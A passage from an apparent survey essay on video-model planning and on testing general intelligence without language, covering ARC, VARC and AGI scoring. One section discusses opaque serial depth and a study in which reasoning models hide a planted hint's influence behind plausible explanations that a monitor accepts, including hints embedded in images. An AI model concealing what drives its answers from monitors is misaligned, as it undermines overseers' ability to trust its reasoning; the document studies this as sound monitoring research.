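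Mazes avoid most of these difficulties because only the elf has to move, the goal is visible and a program can check every rule. Newman and colleagues gave their checker the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes. Such a program is much harder to write for everyday tasks, as is also true of VideoRLVR's rewards. An early, blurred estimate may also hide small details that matter, such as whether the robot has a firm grip on a glass.

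Faster models can be harder to read even on mazes. Choosing the best-scoring seeds multiplied success on 8 × 8 mazes by 1.3 for a version of HunyuanVideo-1.5 that uses only eight denoising steps, compared with 5.5 for Wan2.2. Wang and colleagues found that when they cut their model from 50 steps to four, the first step sometimes removed so much noise that the candidates were hard to see. The model's score on their visual puzzles also fell from 0.685 to 0.605.

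### How much computation passes between readable states

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a system can work out between states that people can read. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers in pairs has a serial depth of three, because the sums reduce eight numbers to four, then two, then one. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain between one readable state and the next.

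If each token of the language model Gemma 3 is treated as readable, the calculated depth between tokens is at most 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. If a model passes unreadable numbers from one thinking step to the next, the depth grows with the number of steps. In a text diffusion model, which revises a whole passage at each step, the depth stays at that of a single pass if people can read every intermediate draft.

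We can use the same reasoning to roughly estimate what decoding adds to a video model with 40 denoising steps, where one pass through the network has depth D.

| What a viewer can read | Longest unreadable stretch |
|---|---|
| Every estimated clean video | D |
| Every estimate from step 5 onwards | 5 × D |
| Only the finished video | 40 × D |

Many of the earliest estimates on VGI-Bench were too unclear to judge, so the middle row is closer to current practice than the top one. These unclear estimates matter because the first few steps seem to determine much of the route.

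The table also makes a video model's plan look easier to read than it is. A text diffusion model feeds its readable draft into the next step, but a video model feeds in its noisy state, which may carry information that the decoded picture doesn't show. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a state is readable by seeing if people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. People can use a decoded picture of a maze to answer "Which way will the elf go?" but not "Why did it reject the other route?"

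They also point out that a readable state shows one moment of a computation without explaining it. A language model's written reasoning can explain more because it imitates people explaining themselves. Ordinary footage mostly shows what people did, so a model trained to imitate it is less likely to show the steps of an argument.

### Written reasoning can hide the source too

Having the system explain its plan in words may not be safer, because a written explanation can also be misleading. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, studied 18 models that take both images and text. The models often settled on an answer early, and their later reasoning tended to reinforce it. Models trained specifically to reason step by step corrected more of their mistakes.

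The researchers then gave four of the models maths problems contained entirely in an image, and added a misleading text hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen answer B. They used only problems that each model usually solved without a hint. The hints often changed the answer, so the researchers asked another model to read the written reasoning and judge whether the answer came mainly from the text or the image.

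The hint's influence was harder to detect in the models trained to reason. They mentioned the hint more often, but worked it into long explanations that seemed to be based on the image. A monitor looking for a hint could often find it, while one asked only about text and images tended to accept the explanation. The other models' shorter reasoning more often contradicted the image, which revealed the hint's influence. GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original monitor in a smaller check, so a weak monitor probably doesn't explain the difficulty.

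Most of the hints had a similar effect when the researchers put them in the image, so a vision-only system that had learned to read could be vulnerable too. A note on a kitchen wall might change what a robot does, while the video of its plan shows only an ordinary movement. To check whether the note affected the plan, a viewer could cover it in the starting picture and generate the plan again from the same seed, since a new seed might change the route anyway. Covering an equal-sized blank patch of wall instead would show how much the plan changes when nothing relevant is missing.

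## Choosing and interpreting tests of general intelligence

A readable plan helps with one task at a time. To judge how many tasks a system could do or learn, someone has to test it, and every test measures an ability through some modality. When a system gets a written logic problem wrong, the score doesn't show whether it is bad at logic or at reading.

### Testing people without words or sight

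Psychologists needed to test people's intelligence without words long before anyone needed to test machines that way. In 1917 the US Army wanted to test its recruits, but many couldn't read English, so its psychologists made a written test, Army Alpha, and another with pictures and mimed instructions, Army Beta. In the same year Rudolf Pintner and Donald Paterson published a set of puzzles with blocks and boards that deaf children could do without hearing a question. Psychologists still use tests like these. In the Universal Nonverbal Intelligence Test, for example, the examiner explains the tasks with gestures, and the child answers by pointing or moving things.

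Raven's Matrices, the pattern puzzles on which the deaf woman called Chelsea did badly, date from 1938. Each puzzle is a set of patterns with one piece missing. For example, if the shape stays the same along each row and the number of dots rises from one to three across the columns, the missing piece in the bottom right corner must have the bottom row's shape and three dots. The person picks it from six or eight candidates and doesn't have to say anything.

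How intelligent someone seems can depend heavily on the test. Jeffery Braden pooled several decades of studies in 1994 and found that deaf people average close to the hearing norm on nonverbal tests but about 15 points below it on verbal ones. In 2007 Michelle Dawson and colleagues gave autistic children Raven's Matrices and a standard battery with many spoken questions. The children averaged around the 56th percentile on the matrices and the 26th on the battery. Verbal tests probably underestimate how well some of these people reason. But a nonverbal test leaves out vocabulary and general knowledge, so the two kinds of test don't cover the same abilities.

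Another difficulty is that touch versions of these tests for blind people also test memory. Rich and Anderson made a raised version of Raven's Matrices for blind children in 1965, and Newland's Blind Learning Aptitude Test uses embossed dots and lines. A blind child has to feel each pattern piece by piece and remember the pieces, while a sighted child can take in the whole pattern at a glance. Newland handled this by comparing blind children only with other blind children. That is fair within the group, but it doesn't show that a score means the same for a blind child as for a sighted one.

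Even a test without words depends on experience. James Flynn reported that young Dutch men gained about 20 IQ points on a Raven-type test between 1952 and 1982. Reasoning ability can hardly have risen that much in thirty years, so some of the gain probably came from schooling and familiarity with such puzzles. Practice could raise a machine's score even more, because a machine can train on far more puzzles than a person can.

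### One ARC puzzle, and what Chollet meant by intelligence

François Chollet designed ARC to do for machines roughly what Raven's Matrices do for people. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes one of the easier puzzles. Each grid is three cells wide and three high, with one grey cell in each row, and the position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. For example, a grey cell on the left might mean a red row, one in the middle a yellow row and one on the right a green row.

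| | As a person sees it | As a language model usually receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Example, before | Grey cell on the right, then in the middle, then on the left | [[0,0,5],[0,5,0],[5,0,0]] |
| Example, after | A green row, a yellow row, a red row | [[3,3,3],[4,4,4],[2,2,2]] |
| New grid | Grey cell on the left, then on the right, then in the middle | [[5,0,0],[0,0,5],[0,5,0]] |
| Correct answer | A red row, a green row, a yellow row | [[2,2,2],[3,3,3],[4,4,4]] |

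Other rules fit the same examples. One program for generating new versions of this puzzle allows wider grids, where the answer depends on which third of the row contains the odd cell. Nobody could infer that from grids three cells wide. ARC therefore rewards finding a rule that both fits the examples and seems natural to people.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice, across a range of unfamiliar tasks. ARC is meant to require only what he calls core knowledge, such as object persistence, simple counting and basic geometry. But an ARC score alone doesn't measure efficiency, because a person who solves a puzzle after three examples gets the same point as a network that solves it after training on a million similar puzzles.

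The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, suspects that leading language models have had this sort of practice. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" while reasoning about a puzzle, although the prompt did not mention ARC or which colour each number stood for.

### Coloured grids or lists of numbers

The two columns of the table contain the same information. Few people would want to work from the right-hand column, but language models have tended to do better with it. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images did substantially worse than the text-only version.

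*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison in much more detail, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". Each solver had one attempt per puzzle, and some models could also write and run Python.

| Solver | Numbers | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
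|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% | Not tested |

o3 seems to reason about as well as people if we look only at the first column, and hardly at all if we look only at the second. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but any model could show a gap like this.

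Each solver also had to state its rule. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini, working from numbers, proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colour numbers are arbitrary, so a solver looking at colours couldn't have come up with this rule. About 27% of o3's correct answers from numbers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the people's rules.

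Judging the models by how many grids they got right overstated their ability at abstraction when the puzzles were given as numbers, but understated it when they were given as pictures. With pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles when it could use Python, but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

The answer format may explain part of the difficulty. Even when the puzzle was a picture, the models had to write their answer as a table of numbers, while people used a colour editor. The models often got the size of the grid wrong. A system that understood the puzzle but miscounted the columns would score zero, the same as one that understood nothing. A fair visual test would let the system answer with a picture.

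### Separating perception from finding the rule

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much of the failure comes from perception. It compares a model that receives all of a puzzle's images at once with one that works in two stages. In the perception stage, the model describes each image in words without seeing the others, so it can't compare them and start guessing the rule. In the reasoning stage, it receives the images and the descriptions and tries to solve the puzzle.

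| Test | Model | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (small ARC-style grids) | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO (which drawings share an idea) | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE (which objects switch on a light) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

In a further test on ACRE, the stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning. Success rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93.0% that GPT-4o achieved alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning if another model described the images.

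Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the one-stage model failed 44, and 39 of those failures began with misperceiving a grid. The two-stage model failed 37, and 24 of those failures began the same way.

This is good evidence that low scores on such puzzles often reflect poor perception, at least in these fairly old models. But better perception may not explain the whole gain. Describing a picture as "a red L-shape above a blue square" already picks out the features that people find important, which is part of finding the rule. Language models may also reason better about text, as Qwen3-VL-8B did with maths problems. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o still failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles.

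The method also can't transfer directly to a vision-only system, because its first stage produces words. A tester could instead have the system redraw each grid on a clean canvas, or mark which cells belong to the same object.

### What Vision ARC shows

VARC, short for Vision ARC, avoids the translation into words altogether. Hu and colleagues, who presented it at CVPR 2026, treat each puzzle as image-to-image translation, the kind of problem a network solves when it colours a black-and-white photograph. For every cell of the answer, VARC gives each possible colour a probability, and training raises the probability of the right one. It works as follows:

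1. Hu and colleagues train the network on ARC's 400 public training puzzles. A program supplies another 1,000 example pairs for each, which makes about 400,000 pairs in all.
2. They vary each grid's size and position on a canvas of 64 by 64 cells, so that the network learns that a shape is the same shape when it is bigger or further to the left.
3. For the extra training on each new puzzle, which takes about 70 seconds, they add flipped, rotated and recoloured versions of its few examples.
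4. The network processes the new grid at 510 different sizes and positions, and the two most common results become its two attempts.

A network with only 18 million parameters solved 54.5% of the puzzles in ARC-1, the original version of ARC. Combining it with a larger network of a different design, with each adapted to every puzzle four times, raised the score to 60.4%. This is about the human average, but the best human result is 98.0%.

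The visual design mattered a great deal, and training on other puzzles beforehand mattered about as much. Without the canvas, the changes of size and position, and the two-dimensional coding of where each cell lies, a network of about the same size solved 26.8% of the puzzles. A network that skipped step 1 and learned only from each new puzzle's own examples solved 26.4%.

So a system can infer many abstract rules without processing words, which counts against the idea that this kind of reasoning needs language. However, people who already understood the 400 training puzzles wrote the program that generated the extra examples, so their understanding shaped the training data. VARC also has an easier perceptual task than a system with a camera, because it receives each cell as one of ten colour codes and doesn't have to work out cell boundaries from raw pixels.

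A later visual solver uses no words once trained, but a language model helped define the steps it learned. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TraceViT*, trained a network to build its answer in steps, such as moving an object before recolouring it, and reached 67.8% on ARC-1. To get the intermediate grids for training, they had the language model GPT-5.5 split existing solution programs into single actions, then checked the results.

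A system can do well on ARC without being general. VARC can only turn one small grid into another, and it needs solved examples to train on. It couldn't learn a card game by watching one, or find its way home. Chollet's definition of intelligence also concerns a range of tasks, and ARC is a single, narrow family of puzzles.

ARC may not fully test even the skill of using one rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell gave five language models the 400 public training puzzles, then tested each rule in five other ways. The model had to write a program for the rule, tell correct pairs from incorrect ones, make up a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. The three commercial models solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but across all five models only 21% to 58% of the rules passed every test. Some drop is inevitable, since a model with a 90% chance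 of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. But the models also contradicted themselves. When a model wrote a correct program but failed another test, its wrong answer usually disagreed with the program.

### Newer tests with little or no language

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids but combines more rules in each puzzle, so people need about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. The winner of its 2025 competition scored 24.03%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). VARC scored 11.1% on ARC-AGI-2, and TraceViT scored 24.3%. Large reasoning models have since made considerable progress on it, though the ARC Prize Foundation thinks some of this progress may come from training on many similar puzzles.

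ARC-AGI-3 replaces the solved examples with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions. It has to find out what the keys do and what the goal is. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The designers check that each new game differs from older ones by looking at whether one short program could solve both it and an older game.

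This test suits a vision-only system better than almost any other test of general ability, because it removes language from the instructions as well as the puzzles. It would also reveal a weakness in a system like VARC, which has nothing to train on without solved examples. People can solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so that figure may no longer hold.

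ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but not the computation between them, so a system that internally simulates a million possibilities gets the same credit as one that sees the answer at once. That is reasonable if the main concern is avoiding mistakes in the world, but it measures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency.

Other tests cover what children can do before they read well. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions that children aged 3 to 12 can solve with little or no language, such as tracking a line through a tangle or telling similar shapes apart. Models answer in words in the main version and by generating an image in a second version, BabyVision-Gen. On *KidVis* (January 2026), a similar test, children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 and GPT-5 scored 67.3. Low scores on such tasks make it more likely that a model's failures on harder visual puzzles also start with errors in perception.

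### The highest score open to a vision-only system

All these tests cover a narrow range of abilities. The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues covers far more and gives each ability an exact weight, so we can calculate how many points a system loses if it is restricted to images. A perfect result on Raven's-style visual puzzles is worth 2 points out of 100.

Suppose first that the system can read and write text as pictures, and that the tester accepts this in place of ordinary text. It then loses all 10 points for auditory processing and 2 for auditory working memory. It also loses 1 for a memory task called dual n-back, in which the player follows a stream of pictures and a stream of sounds at the same time. The highest possible score is

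**100 − 10 − 2 − 1 = 87**

A strict tester could deduct up to 5 more points for tasks that can involve sound. The examples for popular culture (1 point) include recognising a song, those for long-term association (2 points) include matching voices to names, and two film tasks (1 point each) normally involve dialogue. Subtitles and faces could replace the sound in most of these tasks.

If writing is forbidden too, the result depends on how the tester explains the tasks. Nearly all of them have written or spoken instructions, so a tester who insists on those has to give a score close to zero. The last column below assumes that the tester explains the tasks with examples and pointing but otherwise leaves them unchanged.

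| Ability, 10 points each | With rendered text | Without it | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 | 0 | Nothing |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 0 | Nothing |
| Mathematics | 10 | 0 | Nothing |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10 | 3 | Visual matrices and a card-sorting task |
| Working memory | 7 | 3 | Remembering and changing images, finding one's way |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 2 | Recalling sets of images and designs |
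| Long-term memory retrieval | 10 | 1 | Drawing many different designs quickly |
| Visual processing | 10 | 5 | Spotting what is odd, generating simple scenes, scanning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Speed | 10 | 7 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **87** | **21** | |

The system loses points even for visual processing, because full marks require writing captions and reading charts. Some of my scores in that column are debatable. For example, someone might be able to request a picture of a dog in a park by showing the system other pictures of dogs in parks. The total could reasonably be a few points higher or lower.

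Some of the zeros are clearly due to the test's format. One general knowledge question is what happens when a glass bottle falls on a concrete floor. A video model could show the bottle breaking, but the official test accepts only text. If the tester also allowed visual versions of common sense (2 points), understanding beliefs (2) and planning (1), the maximum score would rise to 26.

Under this definition, whether the images contain text matters far more than whether the system can hear. Removing sound lowers the score by about 13 points, and removing writing as well lowers it by another 60 or more.

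Both totals are upper limits rather than predicted scores. No current vision-only system comes close to 87, and even GPT-5, which had text, images and sound, scored 57. A high total also wouldn't prove that a system is adaptable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition measures how many areas a system covers and doesn't require it to transfer what it knows to new conditions.

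### Whether deafness should count

A well-educated adult who can neither hear nor speak would lose the same 13 points, but we wouldn't conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. When psychologists assess deaf people, they leave out the tests that need hearing and interpret the rest, rather than averaging in a zero for hearing.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer some support for treating machines the same way. They leave touch and motor skills out of their definition because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or actuators. By that reasoning, a missing microphone shouldn't count against a system either. The mental work of recognising a rhythm or noticing a wrong note could be a reason to keep the auditory items, but recognising an object by touch also takes mental work, and their definition excludes it.

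How much deafness lowers the total also depends on how the scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no long-term memory can still collect points for speed, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. One remedy would be a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so that a single zero makes the total zero. A total of zero seems right for a system that can't remember anything from one day to the next, but absurd for one that is merely deaf.

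Memory is needed for almost everything else, while hearing is needed mainly for sound. I think deafness should therefore count against a claim that a system covers all human abilities, or that it can do a particular job such as answering the phone, but not against a claim that it can learn a wide range of tasks. The simplest way to address both kinds of claim is to report the full profile of scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and to say how many points were possible with the system's sensors. A system that scored 80 when its sensors allowed at most 87 would be very different from one that scored 80 because it couldn't remember.

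This allowance needs a limit, or developers could blame any weakness on a missing sensor. When an ability has a visual counterpart, the tester can test that instead. For example, a flashing light can present a rhythm, and a conversation can take place in writing or sign language.

### Why a conversation is the wrong test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing keeps the machine's voice and appearance out of the judgment. A deaf or blind machine has no disadvantage in that respect, but one without language can't take part. An orangutan would fail even if it had just worked out how to float a peanut up a tube.

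A vision-only system that has learned to read could take the Turing test from pictures of the messages. If a system can't use written language, we learn nothing about its reasoning when it fails. Turing thought that passing would be good evidence of thought, but he accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and do badly for that reason.

### A protocol for a fair test

Anyone testing a vision-only system, or comparing it with a language model, could proceed as follows:

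1. Give the same task in two formats, such as a coloured grid and a table of numbers. Let the system answer in a form it can produce, and report both scores.
2. Score perception separately. Before the system solves a puzzle, have it copy the grid or pick an identical one out of several.
3. Test transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Write new puzzles, keep them private, and check each rule in more than one way. On 50 new puzzles by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.
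4. Record all the language involved, including captions, writing in the training images, prompts, prompt rewriters, adapters and any language model that helped to make the training data or mark the answers.
5. Compare the system with people who work under the same restriction and with the same number of attempts.

The perception score makes the overall result much easier to interpret. If a system never solves a puzzle that it has misperceived, then

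**P(solved) = P(perceived correctly) × P(solved, given that it perceived correctly)**

Suppose two systems each solve 30% of the puzzles. The first copies only 40% of the grids correctly, so it solves 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% of the puzzles it perceives properly and needs better vision. The second copies every grid correctly, so it needs better reasoning.

Testers also have to say which people they mean by "human level". On ARC-1, that could be the average human score of 60.2% or the best of 98.0%. The claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that every person can. The number of attempts also matters. VARC's single network fell from 54.5% to 49.8% when it was allowed only one attempt.

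Matching the restriction is harder. To compare people with a language model that receives lists of numbers, a tester should give some people the same lists. Beger and colleagues say nobody has yet done this for ConceptARC. For a system without language, a tester can give the instructions in gestures, as examiners do with deaf children. People can't switch off their language, but repeating a word aloud while they work makes it harder for them to talk themselves through the puzzle.
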